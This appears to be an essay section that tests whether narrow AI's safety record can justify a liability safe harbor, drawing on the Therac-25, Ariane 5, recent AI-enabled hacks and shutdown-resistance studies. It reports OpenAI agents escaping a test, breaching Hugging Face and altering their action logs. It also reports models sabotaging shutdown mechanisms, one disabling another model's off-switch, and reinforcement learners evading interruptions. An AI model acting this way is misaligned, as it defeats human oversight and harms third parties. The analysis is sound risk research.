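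Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent", but The Record expected questions about liability in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Under fault-based liability, the advice of 27 June would help Hugging Face show that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI published that advice itself within two months, whereas Boeing's simulator test became public only through a congressional investigation.

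### General models put to a single task

Claude and OpenAI's research model can do many kinds of work, but in both operations people had set them to hacking. One interpretation is that only the hacking ability mattered, so a narrow tool with the same ability could do the same damage. The 2025 attackers relied mostly on standard security-testing software, which Claude operated for them. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, on OpenAI's agent: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." If this interpretation is right, premise 4 is doubtful, because a superhuman hacking tool would not be safe just because it could only hack.

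The other interpretation is that the models' generality made the attacks possible. A program that could only exploit software flaws would not have behaved as these models did. The behavior behind the Hugging Face incident began outside hacking exercises. In early May, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed and tried to reach the internet. A few days later, another agent needed a file of protein data and left a note asking other agents for it. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work together. The agents later read the research paper about ExploitGym, divided up the work and altered logs of their actions. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services.

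On that view, the two operations support Aguirre's distinction. His scheme would already put systems this autonomous, general and capable under strict liability, so the attacks don't count against a safe harbor for narrow ones.

The evidence suggests that the agents left the test because they were general, since a narrow tool would have been unlikely to search for the scorer. The evidence is less informative about attacks in which a person deliberately aims a tool at a company, as the spies did, because the person supplies the purpose and the tool needs only the skill.

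But hacking well may require broad abilities. Every network has different software, documents and user habits, and a program that can break into most of them has to handle things its developers never saw. There may be few highly capable hacking tools that are narrow in Aguirre's sense, and if so, a safe harbor for them would cover very little.

The safe harbor could still cover general models if regulators went by a product's label. A company could sell a general model only for security testing and call it narrow. ExploitGym consisted entirely of hacking exercises, but that did not limit what the model could do. To apply Aguirre's definition, a regulator would have to test what else a system can do.

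### From 16 minutes to eight hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. These results are in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

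Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or nearly five doublings, in well under a year. AISI had expected slower progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February 2026. Even at the faster rate, five doublings would take about two years. Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, separately found a rate between AISI's two estimates, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

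| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Six long tasks are a small sample. If they were drawn at random from many similar ones, solving all six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time. AISI also relied on experts' guesses of how long many of the tasks take people. But it capped the computing each model could use, so the results understate what the models can do.

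A more serious limitation is that nobody was defending the test systems. AISI says its results do not show how models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Hugging Face's network was real and defended, and the agents got in, but the defenders caught them within days.

Growth this fast makes an old safety record less useful. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, only the last 4.7 months of any record come from systems at least half as capable as the newest. Decades of experience with fixed-code worms provide almost no evidence about the safety of these recent systems.

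### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites the security firm VulnCheck as saying that researchers found most of them with AI's help. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

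This looks like resilience. Attackers have not developed new methods as fast as new flaws have been found, and flaws found by AI seem no more dangerous than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported that AI was helping researchers more than attackers.

But if the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. At 1.4%, attackers have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before if the share was the same. The count also omits undetected attacks. And the share is a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe, because a worm can do enormous damage with a single widespread flaw.

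Fixing software flaws has been slower than finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and software projects access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. By 2 November the company had counted 37,966 findings, many of them still unchecked. It had reported 4,866 to maintainers who had yet to fix them, and its public list marked only 217 as fixed, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

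The gap between findings and fixes is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the list on 8 September and 2 November. In those eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, about 215 a day, and marked 15 more as fixed. At that rate of fixing, the 4,866 would take nearly 50 years.

That projection is too pessimistic, because the list misses many repairs. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed. Anthropic notes that some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it. The list also covers only open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Large companies seem to be keeping up better. According to Anthropic, one release from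 the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

People still have to check what the AI reports, and too few are available to do it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that in six months the company had reviewed about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws and was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It now sends unchecked reports to maintainers who volunteer, so they do the checking. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had finished assessing 25 such reports. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity.

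Curl may not be typical, but every false report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if repairs keep pace, since an attacker's AI may also find any flaw left unrepaired. A safe harbor for flaw-finding tools could therefore require their developers to pay for checking reports and repairing flaws, work that volunteers often do.

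## Therac-25 and Ariane 5: clean records that did not carry over

A safety record can mislead even when the software has hardly changed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, in part because of a software fault that had hurt nobody on an earlier model. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight because of guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

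The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 are relevant to premise 4, the forecast that whatever limited the harm from past narrow systems will also limit the harm from future ones. Engineers made a similar forecast about each machine and were wrong for different reasons.

### The blown fuses of the Therac-20

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits, government files and letters.

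AECL and a French partner had built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to existing machines that could run without one. Both models kept their hardware interlocks, which physically hold the beam off when something is wrong. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer and reused parts of the older software. It left out some of the interlocks and relied on software to do the same checks.

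A turntable inside the Therac-25 put different equipment in the beam's path for each kind of treatment. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current that electron treatment does, because the X-ray equipment absorbs much of the beam. The wrong combination of beam and turntable position could therefore badly injure a patient.

A Therac-25 malfunctioned in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, after an operator corrected a typing error. She had entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it did not detect changes completed within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed set for X-rays.

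The Therac-25's screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one the operator had requested, so she pressed a key to continue, as was usual. The patient should have received 180 rads but, according to later simulations, received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the overdose. A second patient was overdosed in the same way three weeks after the first, and died on 1 May.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. By the rule of three, we can infer from this only that the risk was below about 0.6% per patient. Conditions had probably also changed, since the fault occurred only when the operator edited entries quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice.

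Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the fault on a Therac-20 that his center used for teaching. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class started, then not at all for months. Borger found that beginners edited the settings in unusual ways, and that some of their editing sequences triggered the same bug. Leveson and Turner explain that independent circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off, so the bug was only a nuisance.

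The Therac-20's interlocks kept its software faults from injuring patients, so a count of injuries would have made the software look safe. The blown fuses were near misses, but nobody recognized them as such until after the deaths in Tyler.

AECL had also assumed that past use made the software reliable. It left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that simulator tests and field use had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion and gave no justification. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a notification before sale, a procedure for devices substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. A safe harbor that accepted narrowness alone would work much the same way, though Aguirre's would at least require a safety case.

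AECL also described the Therac-25's record as cleaner than it was. In February 1986 it told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Two other patients had already received overdoses, and AECL had investigated one of those accidents. It never managed to reproduce that failure, but it modified a switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later wrote that this claim was one reason the staff did not suspect an overdose.

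A different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima in January 1987, and the patient died in April. AECL recalled the machines that year for design changes, including hardware safeguards that can protect patients from bugs nobody has found yet. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is "a quality of the system in which the software is used", not of the software itself. Thirty years later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

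### Ariane 5's flight path

Ariane 5 had two guidance units, one active and one on standby, that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, especially the software. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to one calculation in that software:

1. A function that aligned the guidance units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. Ariane 4 needed this so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a long realignment. Ariane 5 did not need it.
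2. The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that holds nothing above 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the conversion failed.
4. The software responded to the error by shutting down its unit, as its specification required. The standby unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.
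5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

The engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven numbers that might not fit. They protected only four, to avoid overloading the computer, and left the other three unprotected because they believed those numbers were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

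A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem, but the engineers simulated the whole flight with software models in place of the real guidance units. The Inquiry Board saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. It thought the project had treated software as correct until someone showed a fault, and it recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

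### When a record transfers

The two failures suggest that a safety record carries over to a new system only if whatever produced the record is still present and conditions stay within the range already tried. The Therac-25 lacked the interlocks that had protected the Therac-20's patients. Ariane 5 kept its predecessor's guidance units but flew them at speeds outside the range in which they had worked.

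The same test applies to some cases without reused software or a new machine. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, and Waymo's record on surface streets did not predict its trouble with closed freeway lanes.

Applying the test requires knowing what produced the clean record, which a count of accidents doesn't show. AECL could have learned this from the Therac-20's fuses. The test also requires judging which differences matter, since no two systems or situations are identical. Ariane 5 differed from Ariane 4 in many ways that had no effect on the guidance units.

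A system that fails the test may still be safe, but its old record is no longer good evidence of that, so the developer needs new evidence from analysis and testing under the new conditions.

Legislators could write the test into a safe harbor. The Board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, and such a statement would have shown that Ariane 5's flight path was outside those limits. The law could likewise require a developer to state the speeds, quantities and surroundings in which its system built its safety record. The safe harbor would lapse if the developer used the system outside those conditions without new tests.

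### What changes with superhuman narrow AI

Some of the conditions behind the existing record will probably change as narrow systems become more capable, and others may not.

| Condition | Most narrow systems so far | Superhuman narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast at simple actions | Fast at complex decisions too |
| Skill | Often stuck when a method fails | May find another method |
| Reach | Often one firm, plane or battery | Probably more money, equipment and connections |
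| Human understanding | Experts could usually explain a failure, given time | Experts may not recognize a failure in time |
| Domain | Limited | Still limited |
| Legal duties | Ordinary liability and safety rules | Much the same under Aguirre's safe harbor |
| Physical limits | Fuel, weight, range | Much the same for machines, weak for software |

The loss of human understanding is the closest parallel to the missing interlocks. The Patriot officers who held their fire in 2003 suspected that something was wrong. Bainbridge thought people could not reliably check a computer with better judgment than their own, so a company could keep the same people overseeing a system and still lose the protection they provided.

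A defender of the safe harbor can fairly cite the last three rows. Narrow systems built their safety record mostly under ordinary liability, and the safe harbor would leave that liability in place. A limited domain also rules out some accidents, however capable the system is.

The physical limits help more for some products than for others. A robotaxi that drives better than any person still has the weight and speed of a car, so much of the record on ordinary crashes could transfer to it. A superhuman hacking program has no comparable limit, and the records of WannaCry and NotPetya would transfer poorly to it because they ran fixed code.

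### Many unlike systems or a few similar ones

The test makes it hard to choose a reference class for superhuman narrow AI. A broad class could include every autopilot, trading program and automated weapon of recent decades. Its record is long, but most of it comes from systems that people could understand and outwit. A closer class would include only systems that are narrow, autonomous and better than the best people at something consequential. These resemble the new systems, but they are few and have not run for long.

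Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, so adding them would make the close class's record much longer. But it would add almost no exposure to serious harm, because a chess program can't hurt anyone by winning. AlphaFold's record has a similar limitation, because people decide how to act on its predictions.

Medical accelerators had a 35-year history by the time of the Therac-25 overdoses, which Leveson and Turner report have been described as the worst series of radiation accidents in that history. But most of that record came from machines with hardware protection, and the Therac-25's own record was short. AECL installed only 11 Therac-25s, the first in use since about 1983, so their clean record before June 1985 covers fewer than 27 system-years. By the rule of three, this was too little to rule out one overdose per machine every nine years. Six overdoses occurred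 over the next 20 months, about one for every three system-years.

A regulator can use both classes, but the small chance of being wrong will dominate the estimate, as it did for the regulator who trusted a design. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure that the broad record applies to a new system, with a catastrophe risk of 1 in 100,000 a year if it does and 1 in 100 if it doesn't. The estimated risk is then:

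(0.9 × 0.00001) + (0.1 × 0.01) = about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 a year

A broad record ten times as long might lower the 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, but the estimate would still be about 1 in 1,000. Counting more autopilots and trading programs would therefore barely change it. The regulator would learn more from evidence about whether the new system has the same safeguards and works under similar conditions.

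### The debate over AI as normal technology

A defender of premise 4 needs reasons to expect those safeguards to last. The most developed ones are in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people and institutions keep control of it. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

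Part of their case is that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it.

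They also think people can control AI without approving each of its actions. They expect such approval to become a rubber stamp in most settings, or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited access, automatic stops and reversible actions. Where a task requires superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can give the fast part to a narrow tool and leave people in charge of the whole. If controls like these contained past failures and remain in place, much of the record could carry over.

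Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful reference class for estimating the risk from AI, so they could not accept narrow AI's clean record so far as a basis for estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Yet they predict slow adoption from a very broad reference class, past technologies in general. This is defensible because the pace of adoption depends largely on people and organizations, which have changed little, while how a system fails depends more on the system itself.

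The essay's confidence in gradual trust is harder to defend. It argues that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. The guidance software that failed on Ariane 5 had performed reliably on Ariane 4. Starting with easier tasks helps only if someone also tests the system under the conditions of the next task. The essay also leaves out military AI, which accounts for some of the deadliest cases in the record.

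*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis predictor, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. It also expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough that arguments about what it can't do no longer hold. If that happens, conditions would be far outside any range already tried.

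The evidence of rapid adoption is weaker for narrow systems than for general ones. The reply itself attributes the rapid spread of chatbots to their generality, which lets people use them without special installation or training. A sepsis predictor requires a purchase, technical work and staff training, so narrow products may well spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

But even if most firms adopt a tool slowly, one careless user can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 1,000 firms want a powerful trading or hacking tool and 99% of them wait for thorough tests, ten will still use it before those tests are done.

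By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more emphasis on how much AI could change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first test. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society.

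They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They don't apply this to narrow systems, but success is easy to verify in many narrow tasks, such as whether a trade made money or a break-in worked. Superhuman ability may therefore arrive early in some domains a safe harbor would cover.

Kapoor and colleagues say institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform to keep providing it. They want resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI's risks, and they call it the most neglected defense today. If they are right, the institutions that contained past failures will contain future ones less well unless people reform them in time.

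Such reforms can take years. When the Therac-25 injured its first patients, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious accidents with medical devices. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, four years after the deaths in Tyler. If AI's hacking ability kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about a thousandfold in four years.

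## What limited the harm in each case, and what the record leaves out

To judge whether the protections behind narrow AI's record will last, a regulator has to know which ones limited the harm. Under Premise 3, it was narrowness. The other possible explanations are built-in limits such as trading pauses and interlocks, limited resources or capability, people who stepped in, and chance.

### Nine failures compared

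The table lists nine failures of narrow software, roughly from the fastest to the slowest. It omits the cyberattacks that used general-purpose models and cases in which people clearly made the decision themselves, such as the Vincennes and Minab. It includes Patriot, although a person approved at least one of its two shots, because the crews had so little time to question the software. The last column gives a rough estimate of what would have followed if nothing else had intervened.

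| Failure | How fast | What stopped or limited it | Without that |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Maersk | 62,000 computers in seven minutes | It ran out of computers, and a power cut saved one copy of the directory (chance) | Up to four more weeks of recovery |
| Flash Crash | 13 minutes to the pause | Probably the exchange's automatic pause (built-in limit) | A deeper fall in E-Minis |
| Knight Capital | $10 million a minute for 45 minutes | Staff (people) | A loss of $1 billion after 98 minutes |
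| WannaCry | Around the world within hours | A researcher (people) who came across a check in the code (chance) | More locked computers, including in hospitals |
| Patriot in 2003 | Two aircraft in under two weeks | Officers who held their fire, then a ban on firing (people) | More aircraft shot down, perhaps many at once |
| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents in six weeks | The regulator and the company (people) | Probably a crash sooner or later |
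| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes in 19 weeks | Regulators (people) | Over 15 crashes in the life of the fleet, by the FAA's estimate |
| Therac-25 | Six overdoses in 20 months | A recall (people) that added hardware safeguards | Another overdose every three or four months |
| Robodebt | A$46 million of invalid debts a month for 38 months | Two lawsuits (people) | About A$550 million more each year |

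People ended seven of the nine failures. They ended the Knight and WannaCry failures within a day, but took between several days and three years to end the other five. The only reason these delays did not lead to a far larger disaster is that each week added a limited amount of harm.

### Removing one factor at a time

We can roughly test each explanation by imagining the case without that factor but otherwise unchanged. Removing human intervention makes the largest difference. The MAX would have kept flying and Robodebt would have kept issuing debts, because nothing in either system would have stopped it.

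Chance mattered most in determining how severe the worst moment was. The Patriots misidentified two fighters, but they could have misidentified an airliner instead. Several cases, including the Flash Crash and the worms, would also have been worse if more money or capability had been involved.

AECL's Therac-20 and Therac-25 offer the clearest comparison in these cases of the effect of built-in limits, and it is close to an experiment. The two machines shared a software fault, but only the Therac-20 had circuits that made the fault harmless.

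We can test whether narrowness limited the harm by supposing that a general-purpose system had the same role and access. A general AI that controlled one plane's stabilizer and had no other connections could still have crashed only that plane, because its wiring would have limited the harm, as it did with MCAS. A general system that sent out Robodebt's letters would have billed the same people. Having a narrow task also did not contain the worms or keep Patriot from shooting down planes.

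Narrowness did help in another way, since Knight's router, MCAS, the Therac-25 and Waymo's cars never acquired access that their operators had not given them. The router sent far too many orders, but only through connections it already had. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out of a test environment and into another company's servers. This benefit of narrowness fits Aguirre's point about predictable scope, but it limits harm only if the original access was modest, and it doesn't apply to narrow programs whose one task is to gain access, such as worms.

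Narrowness may have contributed to some of the failures. The fund's selling program accounted for trading volume but not price. Patriot's software classified the Tornado by its flight path and had no information that a British plane was returning home. A system with a narrow task can be given broader information, but developers tend to give it only what the task seems to need.

The test can underrate a factor when two safeguards overlap. Knight's trading partners would probably have cut it off if its staff had not acted, so imagining the case without only the staff's response makes that response look less important than it was. Narrowness could also matter more combined with other limits than by itself.

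### Systems that did not resist being stopped

A better argument for the safe harbor is that none of these systems acted to prevent people from stopping it. MCAS comes closest to an exception, because it pushed the nose down again after the pilots had raised it. But it did nothing to stop the crew flying from Denpasar from cutting power to the stabilizer. The worms were hard to stop because there were so many copies, and WannaCry contained an off-switch.

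People therefore only had to notice the failure and act, though they were often bad at both. A system that hid its failure or disabled its off-switch would have made their job much harder. Such resistance could turn a moderate accident into a very large one by making the failure last longer.

General-purpose models sometimes resist shutdown in tests. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave 13 language models a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task. Some did so up to 97% of the time despite instructions not to interfere.

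Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that resistance to shutdown vanished once the instructions made clear that allowing it took priority over the task, which points to confusion about conflicting orders rather than a drive to survive. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a similar disagreement. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompt did not stress the importance of the goal. But in another team's experiments, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model it had worked well with, even though the prompts did not stress the goal.

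A system's behavior matters more than its motive to someone trying to shut it down. But these experiments can't show whether narrow systems are safer because they are narrow or because they are less capable, since the models tested were both general and highly capable.

The nine failures can't settle the question either. In eight of them the software followed fixed rules, and only Waymo's cars relied on machine learning. Software that follows fixed rules can't learn that being stopped interferes with its task, so those eight cases provide no evidence about narrow systems that learn.

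### When the off-switch is part of the task

Narrow programs that learn have interfered with their own off-switches in simple experiments. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a kill switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train a system that doesn't learn to avoid it.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested this with two small learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. Each had to cross a simulated warehouse on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares. It lost one point for every step and earned 50 for reaching the goal. The direct route led through a square where, half the time, an interruption froze the program until the episode ended at 100 steps. A longer route led over a button that turned the interruption off.

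Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route over the button takes 14. On the direct route the program scores 40 points half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −30. With the button, it scores 36 every time.

Unlike A2C, Rainbow did not learn to press the button, because the interruption never counted against the direct route. When the interruption overrode a move, the researchers had Rainbow learn from the move that actually took place instead of the one it had chosen.

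Both programs were far narrower and less capable than the models in the shutdown experiments, but those limits did not stop A2C from pressing the button. It did so because the button was within reach, pressing it raised the score, and its learning method took interruptions into account. Leike and colleagues built the warehouse to pose this problem, so the result shows that such behavior is possible but not how common it is.

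Even simpler programs can evade a control. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who let programs evolve. In one, Ofria tried to keep small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying eventually sped up anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

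Ofria then varied the inputs. Programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed his test. None of these programs planned to evade it. Ofria had deleted every program the test caught, so the ones it missed remained. In another anecdote, researchers limited the processor time available to programs written by an automatic bug-fixing tool. The tool produced programs that slept forever and so never reached the limit.

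Nobody has seen a superhuman chess program resist being switched off, but this is weak evidence that other narrow AI wouldn't, because a chess program can only choose moves, and no move affects the power supply. A superhuman hacking tool is built to defeat safeguards like monitoring software and remote off-switches. A trading program is somewhere in between. If its developers rewarded it for completing large sales, it could learn to sell just slowly enough to avoid triggering an automatic pause.

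Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a series of increasingly capable narrow trading programs in a simulated market that includes the order limits and the off-switch. If narrowness protects people, even the best program should not interfere with the controls, but if modest capability protects them, interference should become more common as the programs improve. They would also need general models of similar trading skill for comparison. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the gridworlds with language models, so narrow and general systems already have some tests in common.

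### Failures that nobody investigates

The nine cases are famous failures, not a random sample, so seven out of nine is not an estimate of how often people stop a runaway system. A failure becomes famous when the ordinary safeguards don't work and somebody with legal powers investigates. When an order limit blocks a mistaken trade, there is usually no inquiry. Citigroup's controls blocked part of a mistaken order, and the public learned how much only because the rest went through.

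Defenders of the safe harbor can fairly point out that a list of disasters leaves out every error that never became one. Built-in limits therefore probably do more good than the table suggests, and narrowness may too.

But the same bias also hides minor incidents, because investigators often discover them by looking back after a major one. Knight's $7.5 million error of 2011 and the Lion Air flight from Denpasar attracted attention largely because something worse followed. Similar incidents in systems that have not yet had a disaster may be recorded only in company files, and armies can classify theirs. A field with no major accident can therefore look safer than one whose major accident was thoroughly investigated, even if both have had the same number of near misses.

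### Tasks that people kept for themselves

The record's most important omission is the work that institutions never automated. Institutions have usually kept people in charge where mistakes would be worst. Nuclear-armed states keep people in the decision to launch, airlines still put two pilots in every airliner, and the US Army has restricted the Patriot missile system's automatic mode. Most of the record therefore comes from tasks that somebody had already judged safe enough to automate.

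Institutions' choice of which tasks to automate can produce a record without catastrophes even if narrowness does not make software safer. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and software doing any one of them would have a 1% chance of failing seriously each year. A failure would cost $1 million in 90 of the tasks and $10 billion in the other ten. If institutions automate only the 90, no single failure will cost more than $1 million.

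Over 20 years, the software will fail about 18 times and do $18 million of damage in total, with no catastrophe. If institutions also automated the other ten tasks with equally narrow and reliable software, the chance of at least one $10 billion failure would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

Institutions have sometimes automated dangerous decisions, and the Patriot and 737 MAX cases are cause for concern. The setting also affects how much harm general systems can do. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the attack on Hugging Face had limited immediate consequences, but that similar behavior in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

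Institutions may stay cautious, as a defender of the safe harbor could reply, but then the record is evidence for trusting their judgment about what to automate, not for trusting every system that counts as narrow. Aguirre's safe harbor could also change what they automate. If it steers companies toward narrow systems, as he intends, those systems will probably take over tasks that nobody has automated before and that therefore have no track record.

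### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people can't find in their own past any disaster that would have prevented them from existing. Such disasters would be missing from the record even if companies and armies reported everything. They call this blind spot the anthropic shadow and think it leads people to underestimate such risks.

Their example is the eruption of a supervolcano. Let *P* be the chance of an eruption in some long period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1. Eruptions occur on 50 of them, and people survive on only five of those 50. People are then alive on 55 planets, and on five of these they can find traces of an eruption. Survivors who pooled their records would estimate the chance at 1 in 11, although it is really 1 in 2. In general:

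true chance ÷ chance in the survivors' records = (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

Here the ratio is 5.5. It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues would put no confidence in estimates based on history for disasters that nobody could survive. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom had described the same effect for events that could destroy the planet. Both papers deal mainly with natural or cosmic disasters, but the reasoning seems to extend to AI. If an AI catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so the absence of such a catastrophe might seem to prove nothing.

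The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks this is a mistake, because long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people have survived 11 such periods and find traces of one eruption. They could multiply the observed rate of 1 in 11 by 5.5 and conclude that the true chance is 1 in 2. But then ten periods without an eruption would have been remarkable luck. Their history is about 72 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11:

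(1/11 × (10/11)^10) ÷ (1/2)^11 ≈ 72

This ratio does not depend on *Q*, since on either hypothesis they survived exactly one eruption. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth throughout and would have seen it die if it had. The Martian can estimate the risk from Earth's history in the ordinary way, and Thomas sees no reason why someone on Earth with the same information should reach a different answer.

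Thomas's argument has persuaded others interested in these risks. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about the paper, Rose (2024) was more than 80% confident of eventually agreeing with it entirely. Some commenters preserved a version of the shadow, but only by making unusual assumptions about which observers to count.

Thomas accepts that selection can bias a record in other situations. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is little evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. Selective automation resembles this example more than the anthropic shadow does. Institutions mostly automated tasks where they expected errors to be bearable, so the bearable errors that followed are poor evidence about the tasks they didn't automate.

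For most harm from narrow AI, the dispute over the shadow makes almost no difference. Two plane crashes or a $10 billion worm leave nearly everyone alive to record them, and when *Q* is 1, the formula gives a ratio of 1, which means no underestimate. The shadow could matter only to a defender who counts nothing short of human extinction as a catastrophe. Even if Thomas is right and survival is good evidence, a few decades with narrow AI are too short to show that the yearly risk of extinction is very small.
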